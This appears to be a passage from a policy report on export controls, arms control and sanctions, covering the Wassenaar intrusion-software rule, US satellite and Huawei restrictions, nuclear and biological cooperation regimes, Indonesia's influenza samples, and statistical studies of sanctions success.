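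This arrangement is less uniform than a common list. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names seven EU countries that adopted national lists, and Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) shows that such lists still existed in July 2026. Goods move freely inside the EU, so an exporter can ship an item to a member state that does not control it and sell it abroad from there. Enforcement is also incomplete. A European Parliament briefing reported by WorldECR found that Western components still reach Russian weapons through intermediaries in China, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere.

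Wassenaar remains useful as the place where officials work out what to control. In a June 2026 analysis, SIPRI notes that members discussed quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing there before adopting national controls on them. Proposals for a replacement body have gained little support.

American disengagement may do more damage than the Russian veto. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back contact with foreign governments. Washington has also used its controls on China, including those on AI chips, as leverage in trade talks, and China has retaliated with controls on critical minerals. SIPRI sees this as a change in the purpose of export controls, which traditionally applied to every buyer and served a shared aim, whereas sanctions targeted one country to change its behaviour. The more governments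 use export controls to extract concessions, the less reason others have to believe that items are listed because they are dangerous.

### A rule against spyware that caught defenders

In December 2013 Wassenaar's members agreed to control tools for "intrusion software". Britain had proposed the rule after reports that European companies were selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. The rule was meant to protect human rights as much as states, but the members added it to a list designed for weapons and dual-use goods.

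The definition covered software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections, and then takes or alters data or makes the device run instructions from outside. The members controlled the equipment and programs used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with such software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

Security researchers often do the same things as spyware makers. Someone who finds a flaw in a phone usually proves that it matters by writing an exploit, a short program that uses the flaw to take control. The exploit fits the definition of intrusion software, so explaining how it works to the phone's manufacturer in another country could count as exporting controlled technology, even though the manufacturer needs the explanation to fix the flaw. Sergey Bratus and three other researchers described this problem in 2014.

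EU countries began applying the control at the end of that year. The American version, which the Commerce Department proposed in May 2015, was stricter. It would have required licences for every destination except Canada, and the department said it would refuse most applications for tools that supported previously unknown exploits. The department received more than 260 comments, most of them critical, and withdrew the draft to rewrite it. That autumn, HP pulled out of sponsoring a hacking contest in Japan because of the legal complexity. Contestants would have demonstrated new flaws so that manufacturers could repair them.

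In 2016 Wassenaar's members accepted few of the changes the United States wanted. In December 2017 they agreed to exempt technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". They also narrowed the control on tools from those that operate or communicate with intrusion software to those that command and control it. Software that only installs updates with the owner's authorization became exempt too. The United States brought the revised control into force in March 2022.

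The evidence of harm consists of companies' comments and incidents such as HP's withdrawal, and nobody can count the flaws that researchers kept to themselves. Still, the episode shows that a consensus body can correct a bad security rule when experts explain the damage. Russia, which had annexed Crimea in 2014, was still taking part when the members agreed on the correction, so neither its membership nor bad relations with the West had been enough to stop the arrangement from working.

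### American satellites before and after 1999

Between 1992 and 1996 the US government moved commercial communications satellites from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. This made it easier for American companies to get licences to launch their satellites on cheap Chinese rockets. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket crashed just after lift-off, destroying a satellite built by the American company Loral. Loral's engineers helped review the accident, and their findings reached China without a licence. A congressional investigation later concluded that Loral and another manufacturer, Hughes, had given China information that could make its rockets more reliable.

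In October 1998 Congress ordered satellites and their parts back onto the munitions list, and the change took effect in March 1999. This case is unusually well suited to testing securitization because the vote shows that the relevant audience accepted the security argument before the effects appeared, and the satellites themselves were the same before and after the change.

The munitions rules still applied to American parts after export, so a European manufacturer that used even one needed US government permission to launch or resell the whole satellite. The French manufacturer Alcatel responded by marketing satellites without American parts, and China launched one in 2007.

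American manufacturers also lost market share, though estimates of the loss vary widely. The Aerospace Industries Association, the industry's lobby group, said the American share of world satellite exports fell from about three-quarters in 1995 to about a quarter in 2005. *The Economist* reported in 2008 that the American share of commercial satellite manufacturing had fallen from 83 percent in 1999 to 50 percent.

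These figures probably overstate the rule's effect. The lobby group's comparison starts in 1995, before satellites had fully moved to the Commerce list, so it mixes the effect of the 1999 change with earlier trends. American companies also built large satellite networks for mobile phones during the boom of the late 1990s. Two of the best known, Iridium and Globalstar, went bankrupt, and orders collapsed along with the wider telecommunications market. European manufacturers were merging into stronger competitors at the same time. Operators worldwide ordered only about twenty large commercial satellites in a typical year, so a few contracts could change the shares considerably.

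A Commerce Department survey published in 2014 gives a more direct estimate. American space companies and organizations attributed roughly $1 billion to $2 billion in lost sales between 2009 and 2012 to export controls. Satellite manufacturers worldwide earned more than $10 billion a year then, so even the higher figure is only a few percent of their revenue. The companies had an interest in reporting large losses, but the survey could not count sales lost to customers who never asked for a quotation. The controls harmed American exporters but probably explain only part of the fall in market share.

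The evidence on scientific collaboration is thinner. At a 2007 National Research Council workshop, space scientists said that universities had kept some foreign students off projects and that Americans in some meetings had been unsure what they could tell European partners. The State Department had created an exemption for university research in 2002, but many universities interpreted it cautiously because a mistake could bring criminal penalties. These accounts show how the rules discouraged cooperation, but not how many projects they stopped.

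The Defense and State departments told Congress in 2012 that most communications satellites could leave the munitions list without harming national security. Congress gave the president back the power to move them, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce list in 2014. Exports to China remained barred. The return should have provided a second test, because the American share would have recovered if the controls had caused its fall. But orders for large communications satellites soon dropped, and from 2019 the American company SpaceX launched thousands of small satellites for its own Starlink network. Any rise in the American share after that is weak evidence of the effect of export rules.

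### Huawei in the standards meetings

In May 2019 the United States put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on its Entity List, which meant that anyone sending it American goods, software or technology needed a licence. Huawei was one of the largest contributors to 3GPP, the partnership that writes the standards for mobile networks, including 5G. Its engineers worked there with competitors from the United States and Europe.

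The first visible effect was on scientific publishing. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a US-based association that publishes journals and writes the Wi-Fi standards, told its editors that Huawei employees could no longer review or edit papers, because it feared that sending them unpublished manuscripts would count as exporting technology. Chinese scientists protested, and a professor at Peking University resigned from two editorial boards. The IEEE lifted the restriction on 2 June, days after it became public, when the Commerce Department had clarified the rules. Huawei's employees could remain members and attend standards meetings throughout the dispute.

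US export rules do not cover published information, so an American engineer at a standards meeting could discuss a proposal that was already on a public website. But engineers also settle technical disputes in private conversations and unpublished drafts, and it was unclear which of these required a licence. A temporary licence issued in May 2019 allowed work on 5G standards, but the Commerce Department dropped that permission in August and published guidance that left many companies unsure what was allowed.

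The uncertainty restrained American engineers, who had to worry about what they told Huawei, but not the controls' target, Huawei, whose engineers could present their own technology freely. Reuters reported in May 2020, citing industry and government sources, that some American engineers had stopped engaging, which gave Huawei a stronger voice.

In June 2020 the Commerce Department allowed companies to share less sensitive technology with Huawei without a licence to help develop a standard. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross presented this as protecting national security, since the United States would lose influence over 5G if its companies stayed silent. As with encryption, officials still treated the issue as a security matter but changed their view of what security required. The exemption covered only Huawei and its listed affiliates, so the same doubts remained about other Chinese companies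 on the list. In September 2022 the department extended the exemption to every listed company and to some software.

The case for a loss of American influence rests mainly on such accounts, rather than on a measured fall in attendance or proposals. 3GPP publishes its attendance lists and the documents companies submit, so researchers can count both, but they would still find it difficult to isolate the effect of Huawei's listing. The pandemic moved meetings online in early 2020, which made attendance cheaper for everyone, and Huawei's contributions had been growing for years. Counts would also miss companies' main complaint, that engineers attended but said less.

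### Which way out each case shows

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have blocked decisions since 2022, and like-minded governments have responded by moving part of its work to national and EU lists. The blockage arose because the war in Ukraine put members on opposite sides. A new security frame did not cause it, since members had treated these exports as a security matter from the start. CoCom, Wassenaar's Cold War predecessor, shows that a security frame can support close cooperation, at least among governments with a common enemy.

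The satellite law moved responsibility for satellites from one body to another within the same government. The transfer made practical cooperation with foreign companies and scientists harder, although it did not remove satellites from an international regime.

The other two cases fit the list of exits less well. No government took bug reporting or 5G away from the people who handled them, and nobody invoked a security exception. Secrecy is the closest match, since the rules limited what participants could tell one another. But many of the limits came from organizations that restricted communication more than the law clearly required, as the IEEE did with its reviewers. Heavy penalties and an unclear rule can weaken a forum even when every government still supports it.

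In both cases, officials fixed the problem by exempting the cooperative work. This took about a year for Huawei and four years for the Wassenaar text. Most commercial satellites stayed on the munitions list for fifteen years. The Commerce Department could change the Huawei rule itself, but changing the Wassenaar text required the consent of every member, and changing the satellite controls required an act of Congress.

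## Nuclear and biological technology under a security frame

Satellites and mobile-phone standards mattered to governments mainly for military advantage and trade. Nuclear and biological weapons could kill so many people that scientists and politicians have repeatedly called them a threat to humanity and asked rival governments to agree to shared limits. Nathan Sears, an international relations scholar, compared ten appeals to save humanity in a doctoral dissertation he defended in October 2022, according to *Remembering the scholarship of Nathan Sears* (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023).

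### Ten attempts to protect humanity

Sears wanted to explain why states so often fail to act against dangers that could end civilization. In each of his cases, an actor with some authority, such as a group of scientists, named humanity as the referent object and proposed extraordinary measures to save it. Sears then asked whether the great powers came to agree, since no world body can act for humanity without them.

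Sears describes two competing ways of framing the danger. Humanity securitization presents the weapon itself as the enemy and calls for everyone to accept limits, whereas national securitization calls for staying ahead of an enemy state that might get the weapon first. He found that national securitization tended to defeat attempts to protect humanity. According to the dissertation abstract reprinted in the online tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, three things influence which framing wins: the stability of the balance of power, how much sway the domestic groups promoting each framing have over the state, and what leaders believe about the threat. Attempts to protect humanity fail when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

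Sears studied three cases in depth: the control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. He treated the other cases more briefly. The table adds a column to his comparison, showing what a full response would have required states to give up.

| Danger | Outcome for Sears | What states would have given up |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone hole | Partial success | Industrial chemicals with substitutes |
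| Nuclear winter | Partial success | Part of a large surplus of warheads |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Partial success | For most states, weapons they did not have |
| Biological weapons | Partial success | Weapons of doubtful military use |
| National control of atomic energy | Failure | The most powerful weapon yet built |
| Continued possession of nuclear weapons | Failure | The same weapon, after decades of reliance on it |
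| Global warming | Failure | Cheap fossil fuels |
| Climate emergency | Failure | Cheap fossil fuels, faster |
| Biodiversity loss | Failure | Farmland, timber and fish |
| AI | Failure so far | A technology of great commercial and military value |

The added column suggests another explanation, that states agree to protect humanity when doing so requires little of them. Downs and colleagues made the same point about treaties in general. The failures on climate and biodiversity also fit Sears's explanation poorly, because the main obstacle there has been the expense of acting rather than fear of a military rival.

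Sears's definition of failure also risks making his argument circular. He counts an attempt as failed when a credible appeal on humanity's behalf does not produce a response strong enough to reduce or remove the danger, so failed attempts leave the danger in place by definition. His claim that national framing causes failure avoids this circularity only if a researcher can tell which framing had prevailed before looking at what states did about the danger. Cabinet papers, budgets and votes can sometimes provide that evidence. In August 1945, for instance, ten months before the United States presented its plan for international control, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. The order shows that Moscow put national priorities first, but not whether it did so because of the framing or because of the weapon's sheer power.

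The definition also makes the successes hard to classify. Belfield (2023), in *Nathan Sears*, asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as one, since the Soviet Union cheated on it and launched the largest biological weapons programme ever. But CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) credits the treaty with a major part in preventing biological weapons from spreading widely over half a century. Both points can be right, because a treaty may restrain most states but fail to restrain the one with the largest programme.

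Belfield proposes another success that Sears left out, the 1972 ABM Treaty on missile defences. Each side accepted its limits for national security reasons, to avoid a race it might lose, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. President Richard Nixon's 1969 decision to give up biological weapons was similar, since his advisers saw little military use in them for a country with nuclear weapons. Lewis-Jones (2025) argues in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* that efforts to protect humanity can succeed only if states see them as serving their own national security. If so, national framing is an obstacle mainly where leaders expect the dangerous technology to give them an advantage.

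The choice of cases weakens the comparison further. Four of the ten concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate, so they are not ten independent tests. Every case also involves an appeal to save humanity, so the sample leaves out dangers that governments handled without one. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together through the World Health Organization (WHO) to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War, largely as a public health campaign. Without cases like that, the comparison cannot show whether such appeals work better than ordinary technical cooperation.

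### The Baruch Plan and the survival of the bomb

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) covers the efforts of scientists and officials from 1944 to 1951 to prevent an atomic arms race while sharing the benefits of atomic energy widely. In March 1946 an American committee proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run the most dangerous plants, because it doubted that inspectors alone could police national programmes. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its territory would alert the others without gaining much of a lead.

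Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Harry Truman had appointed to the negotiations, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". His main addition was swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would keep its bombs until the system was working.

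The Soviet Union instead wanted governments to ban and destroy the weapons before they settled the controls. That December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

Although Baruch's speech put humanity first, his plan's timetable protected the American monopoly on the bomb. Soviet leaders would have had to open their territory to a body in which the United States could usually count on a majority, and would have had no bomb of their own if the arrangement broke down. Security concerns led Washington to demand harsher penalties than Moscow would accept, rather than making penalties politically unavailable. A milder enforcement clause probably would not have saved the plan, because Stalin was already building a bomb.

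*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations* that builds on Sears's work, examines why states have kept the bomb since then. Its author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, gives two reasons. When scientists invented the bomb, people disagreed about whether it endangered all of humanity. Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognized the danger, governments had built alliances and military plans around the weapon, which made it hard to give up. This is an instance of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what harm it will do.

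The other reason is that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer but far worse. If the risk of nuclear war were, for illustration, 1 percent a year, the chance of a war would be about 4 percent over a four-year presidential term and 63 percent over a century. Each government can expect to leave office before the catastrophe, and so can its successor. The summary also cites surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, but most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. Some felt they could do nothing about it. People can therefore accept that a threat is existential without demanding that their government act.

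Security language plays a smaller part in this explanation than in Sears's, and no part in the political scientist Rabitz's explanation of why new technology is hard to regulate. In his theory, uncertainty about a new technology and unequal capacities among states prevent strong agreements at first. These obstacles shrink with time, but by then people and institutions depend on the technology. Failure in 1946 would have been expected under the explanations of Sears, Rabitz and the 2026 article, so we cannot use the history of the bomb to choose between them.

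### How the nuclear regime combines inspection with help

Governments later accepted a weaker bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards, the accounting rules and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) administers. In return, they were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. The agency's technical cooperation programme supplies training and equipment for work such as cancer treatment, groundwater surveys and pest control.

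Some of this help goes to countries that its donors regard as enemies. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria, which Washington then listed as sponsors of terrorism, together received more than $55 million through the programme between 1997 and 2007. The United States was the largest contributor, and the State Department did not systematically try to block the projects. Most were small and civilian, and because the agency ran them, no donor had to hand equipment directly to an enemy. The help also builds support for inspections, because developing countries have resisted larger safeguards budgets unless money for technical cooperation rose as well.

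Even peaceful nuclear assistance carries some risk. The political scientists Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found in 2014 that countries receiving IAEA assistance related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to have weapons programmes. The assistance may not have caused the programmes, since a government that wants a bomb has a particular reason to ask for it. But the finding is a reason to distinguish supplying radiotherapy machines from training people to handle nuclear fuel.

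The agency can also withdraw its help, though this has not achieved much against determined governments. In June 1994 the IAEA's board suspended non-medical assistance to North Korea, which left the agency three days later. In 2007 the board cut 22 of 55 projects involving Iran, and Iran continued to enrich uranium. The projects were worth far too little to outweigh what either government hoped to gain. (Sanctions on proliferators cost their targets much more.)

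A larger offer worked better for a time. In October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, another route to the bomb. Until then, the offer of aid had secured a long pause in production at the facilities inspectors could see, even though North Korea was still formally at war with South Korea, one of its main donors.

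### Paying a rival to destroy its weapons

The Cooperative Threat Reduction programme went further, because the US Defense Department paid to dismantle the weapons of its former enemy. In November 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, members of Congress dropped a proposal to spend $1 billion of the defence budget on aid to the country, including humanitarian aid. Later that month Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar won a Senate vote of 86 to 8 for a $500 million measure centred on securing and destroying weapons. The security frame probably made the money easier to obtain, although the new proposal was also smaller and had a narrower purpose.

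Over the next two decades the programme helped deactivate more than 7,600 nuclear warheads and destroy about 900 intercontinental missiles. It also helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus send the warheads on their territory to Russia. The programme achieved less than these totals suggest, since arms treaties already required many of the cuts and much of the equipment was old. Its clearest benefit was getting weapons out of service sooner and under better guard than a nearly bankrupt government could have managed alone.

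Several features made the programme acceptable to both sides. The United States mostly supplied equipment and hired contractors, many of them American, instead of giving the Russian government cash. American officials had the right to check how recipients used the equipment. Destroying a missile made the United States safer, so the usual worry about a rival's relative gains did not apply. Russia could not afford to maintain or scrap everything it had inherited, and neither government wanted a terrorist group to steal a warhead.

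Critics in Congress replied that if Americans paid to scrap old missiles, Russia could spend its own money on new ones. The law therefore required the president to certify that each recipient was committed to certain standards, including compliance with arms control agreements. In 2002 the Bush administration could not certify this for Russia because of doubts about its chemical and biological weapons. New projects stalled, including work to remove weapons aimed at the United States, until Congress allowed a waiver.

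Russia let the original agreement expire in 2013. It had more money by then and disliked being treated as a recipient of aid. A narrower arrangement followed, but Russia ended most of the remaining work on nuclear security in late 2014, after its annexation of Crimea. Russia's finances and its relations with Washington had changed, but nuclear weapons had been a vital matter for both governments throughout, so the security frame cannot explain why the cooperation began or ended.

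Chemical disarmament followed a similar pattern. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to destroy their stockpiles and to cooperate with others that ask for help doing so. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and finished destroying them in 2017. It paid most of the cost, with substantial help from the United States, Germany, Britain, Canada and others. The US Congress had earlier stopped funding the main American-backed plant, at Shchuchye, for two years because of doubts about its cost and Russia's own contribution.

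Syria is a harder case, because the governments that organized the help supported opposite sides in its civil war. After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, the United States threatened air strikes. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and Syria joined the convention. Danish and Norwegian ships carried the chemicals away, with Russian and Chinese vessels among the escorts, and an American ship neutralized the most dangerous of them at sea. By mid-2014 Syria had handed over all the roughly 1,300 tonnes it had declared. But its declaration was incomplete, and investigators later held the government responsible for another sarin attack, in 2017. Foreign help made it practical to move and destroy the chemicals in wartime, but the threat of force probably did more to persuade the government to declare them.

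### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 without a verification system, and it has never had inspectors like those who check nuclear and chemical sites. From 1995, its members negotiated a protocol to add verification. Under the 2001 draft, governments would have declared their biodefence work and certain other facilities, inspectors would have made routine visits, and members could have requested investigations of suspected violations. The draft also included measures to promote assistance.

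The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001 and said that further changes could not make it acceptable. That December, at the convention's review conference, it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the meeting broke up without agreement. The United States withdrew from the negotiations by blocking a decision, but remained in the convention.

American officials objected that visits could expose secret biodefence work and companies' trade secrets, that the protocol might weaken export controls, and that inspectors would rarely be able to tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory. The security motive was genuine. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant capable of producing germs, for what officials described as defensive research. Declarations and visits might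 have raised awkward questions about such projects.

The commercial motive was also real, since American drug companies had lobbied against routine visits. But European governments with large drug industries supported the protocol, so fear for trade secrets alone does not explain the American decision. The United States had also accepted routine inspections of its chemical industry in 1997, but American chemical manufacturers had supported those inspections, and a stockpile of nerve agent is easier to recognize than a weapons programme that needs only a few vials of bacteria. The Bush administration was also sceptical of arms control treaties in general. The rejection came before the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters that followed, so it was not a response to a sudden emergency.

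Without a protocol, the convention's promise of assistance is also vague. Article X obliges members to help one another use biology for peaceful purposes, but *BWC Article X* (2025) notes that each government can decide what this requires.

In 2022 the members set up a working group that put verification back on the agenda and planned two new bodies, one to review advances in science and the other to organize assistance. The group decides by consensus. Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions, and in August 2026 the United States did too. It questioned references to "legally-binding" verification, proposed deleting a mention of biosecurity guidelines named after the Chinese city of Tianjin, and opposed letting donors that don't belong to the convention, such as the EU, pay into the assistance fund.

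Several of the hardest disputes at that session concerned economic tools. Importing countries wanted protection against refusals to sell them biological materials and equipment, while exporters wanted to keep control over those sales. The chair also set aside "unilateral coercive measures", meaning economic and trade sanctions, until delegates could work out wording in smaller meetings. Governments that face sanctions and export controls are using the consensus rule to seek limits on them as one condition for accepting a stronger convention.

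By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed formally or informally on 93.5 percent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates how close they are to a deal, because a government's agreement to one paragraph lapses if the whole report fails. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records that an earlier session also ended without a final report. The UN disarmament office (UNODA) lists the last session for 7 to 11 December 2026 on its page *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*.

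Italy's ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, warned in August that the whole process could implode without an agreement. Some delegates have begun to ask whether a different forum might work better. CBW Events suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so governments could discuss investigations there without balancing them against assistance. This would move the issue from one treaty to another for reasons other than secrecy.

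### Indonesia's influenza samples

Since the 1950s, national laboratories had sent influenza viruses to a WHO network, which used them to track the disease and prepare vaccine strains. Early in 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples. It had more human deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country at the time. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian virus. Indonesia had provided the virus for free but might not have been able to buy the vaccine, because rich countries had already reserved much of the world's production capacity.

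Supari claimed that Indonesia owned the viruses found on its territory, drawing on the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty that recognizes states' rights over their genetic resources. American officials and commentators replied that withholding samples endangered everyone. In a 2008 book, she also made a security argument, suggesting that the United States might use the samples to develop biological weapons.

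The order of events suggests access to vaccines was the main motive. Indonesia first complained about vaccines, and in February 2007 the government signed a preliminary agreement with the American company Baxter to develop a vaccine. The accusation about weapons came later and probably helped Supari politically. The settlement dealt with vaccines and money and contained no safeguards against weapons research, which would be odd if fear of such research had caused the dispute.

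In *Existential security*, a critique of Sears's earlier work that addresses this kind of conflict, Hobson and Corry (2023) warn that powerful states may pursue their own interests in the name of humanity, and that a single "humanity" can hide unequal exposure to risk. In the bird flu dispute, which four years of criticism did not settle, those who appealed to a common danger asked Indonesia to give up its bargaining position, but their appeal did not require anyone to provide it with vaccine.

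In May 2011 the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which links virus sharing to vaccine access. Countries share influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, and vaccine makers that receive them sign contracts in which they choose from a list of commitments, such as donating part of their pandemic vaccine to the WHO or reserving part at affordable prices. Companies that use the network also pay a total of $28 million a year towards preparedness. Supari had left office in 2009, which may have made agreement easier. The framework covers physical viruses but not genetic sequences posted online, which companies can now use to develop some vaccines.

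The WHO Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 would apply the same exchange to other pathogens. Participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of their pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO as they produced them, at least half of that as donations. The details depend on an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which governments must adopt before they can sign the agreement. They were still negotiating the annex when a round of talks ended on 18 September 2026, according to WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026). The United States withdrew from negotiations on the agreement in January 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the WHO.

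### When cooperation survived

Cooperation lasted longest where governments gave up something they no longer wanted or could not afford to keep. Russia accepted American help dismantling its missiles while it was poor and stopped once it could pay for the work itself. States that had never tried to build a bomb lost little by accepting the IAEA's inspectors, and Nixon gave up biological weapons he did not expect to need.

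Rivals could support scrapping missiles and burning nerve agent because neither made the recipient stronger. Training in biology is harder to separate from military use, since the skills needed to make a vaccine can also help make a weapon. This helps explain why exporters will not give up control over sales of biological equipment, even under a treaty that obliges them to assist.

Outsiders also had to see enough to be reassured without seeing what the host most wanted to hide. American teams could watch Russians cut up missiles whose designs no longer mattered much, but Russia never opened its main military biological laboratories to them. The United States refused routine visits under the biological weapons protocol partly to protect its biodefence work.

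The durable arrangements made each side's contribution depend on the other's. Countries that received nuclear assistance accepted inspections, and countries that shared virus samples gained a claim on vaccines. Such links can also stall an agreement, as the biological weapons talks have shown, because a government dissatisfied with one half can block both.

These conditions come from a handful of well-known cases, and help alone never persuaded a government in them to give up a weapon it controlled and considered decisive. Ukraine came closest when it surrendered the Soviet warheads on its territory, but Moscow had kept the launch codes, and Ukraine also received fuel for its power stations and written assurances about its borders.

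## Statistical studies of sanctions and public criticism

Governments impose economic sanctions far more often than they bargain over nuclear weapons, so researchers can compare hundreds of cases to help test whether sanctions still work when a dispute concerns security. These comparisons are a weaker guide to relations between the United States and China, because in about four-fifths of cases the countries imposing sanctions were at least as powerful as the target.

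### Success rates by type of goal

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) studied 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000. They scored each case on how far the country imposing the sanctions (the sender) got what it wanted and on how much the sanctions contributed, each from 1 to 4. They multiplied the two scores and counted a product of 9 or more as a success. This threshold is fairly low, since a sender that achieved part of its goal with substantial help from sanctions scores 3 × 3 = 9.

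| Goal | Successes | Observations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change, such as freeing a political prisoner | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| Regime change or democratization | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| Weakening a country's military potential | 9 | 29 | 31% |
| Other major change, such as giving up territory | 10 | 33 | 30% |
| All | 70 | 204 | 34% |

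There are more observations than cases because Hufbauer and colleagues entered some cases several times, under different goals, targets or phases.

Sanctions with modest goals succeeded about half the time, and those with military goals less than a third of the time, but the gap depends partly on how the researchers sorted the cases. *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape 1997) reprints the results of their 1990 edition, which treated nuclear non-proliferation as a modest goal. In that edition, sanctions with modest goals succeeded in 33 percent of cases, and those meant to destabilize a government in 52 percent. By 2007 the researchers had added dozens of cases, moved nuclear weapons programmes into the category of military potential, and combined destabilization with efforts to promote democracy. In the new results, sanctions with modest goals succeeded more often than those in the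 combined category.

War also accounts for some of the successes. Sanctions succeeded nine times against countries that already had hostile relations with the sender, but seven of those nine cases involved military force or the threat of it. Four of the seven come from the Second World War, because Hufbauer and colleagues counted two targets and two goals separately.

Counts published in Cato Unbound extend the series to 2014. Since 1970, sanctions with modest goals have succeeded in 16 of 35 cases (46 percent), and sanctions meant to weaken military potential have succeeded in 7 of 23 (30 percent). All ten attempts to stop minor military adventures failed.

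*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014) presents a larger dataset, TIES, with 1,412 cases. It includes 567 threats that nobody carried out and 672 disputes purely about trade. If success means that the target at least partly gave in, sanctions succeeded in 384 cases, which is 27 percent of the total or 37.5 percent of the 1,024 cases with a known outcome. Counting negotiated settlements as successes raises these shares to 41 and 56 percent.

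These rates combine trade disputes with security disputes, and a single campaign can strongly affect them. Of the 186 non-trade cases that began between 2000 and 2005, 71 were American threats meant to make members of the International Criminal Court exempt Americans from prosecution. Still, the 740 cases outside trade show that governments readily use economic tools there too, which is evidence against the idea that framing an issue as a matter of security makes those tools politically unavailable.

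The Global Sanctions Data Base, which a group of economists launched in 2020, is larger still. Its 2025 release covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. Its compilers judge success mainly from official statements and press reports, although governments have a motive to declare victory. Its categories of goals include ending a war, destabilizing a regime and protecting human rights, but none is for arms control or limits on a technology. Anyone looking for precedents for an AI agreement would have to pick them out by hand.

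### Pape's recount

Pape reviewed the 40 successes in the 1990 edition and accepted five. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the sender's demands after the sender threatened or imposed sanctions, and nothing else explained the concession better. He attributed 18 outcomes to force. In 1948, for instance, the Indian army conquered the state of Hyderabad in four days, so India's economic blockade hardly mattered. He found no meaningful concession in eight cases, classed six as commercial disputes, and judged three impossible to decide. His five successes were 6 percent of the 85 cases, out of 115, that he thought belonged in the dataset.

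One of the five successes that Pape credits to sanctions is South Korea's decision in the 1970s to give up nuclear reprocessing. He credits sanctions there because he lacked firm evidence for any other explanation. Hufbauer and colleagues also count Taiwan as a success, but Pape says Taiwan continued reprocessing after promising to stop.

Some of Pape's recoding is open to dispute. He attributes the British and French retreat from Suez in 1956 to Soviet nuclear threats, while many historians give more weight to Washington's refusal to help Britain defend the pound. Kimberly Ann Elliott, a co-author of the original study, objected more broadly that it tested whether sanctions contributed to an outcome, not whether they caused it. Pape (1998) tried to rebut her in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Contribution is the better test for an AI agreement, since the parties would combine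 penalties with inspections and diplomacy. Pape's test, whether sanctions caused the outcome, matters where penalties have to replace force, as they would between nuclear-armed states.

Whether sanctions on Iraq worked depends on which goal they are judged by. They cut the country's output by nearly half but failed to get its army out of Kuwait. Yet American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not rebuilt its nuclear programme, partly because Saddam Hussein wanted the sanctions lifted. Sanctions can also limit what a government can build, even if they don't change its mind. Pape classes measures that aim only to weaken an opponent's military as economic warfare and leaves them out of his count.

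### Threats that leave no sanction to count

Datasets of imposed sanctions can understate how well sanctions work because they omit the governments that gave in beforehand. Suppose that 100 governments are tempted to build a banned weapon. Fear of sanctions keeps 70 from starting, another 20 stop after an explicit threat, and 10 carry on and are sanctioned, after which one gives in. A researcher who counts only imposed sanctions finds a success rate of 10 percent, although the policy stopped 91 of the 100 governments.

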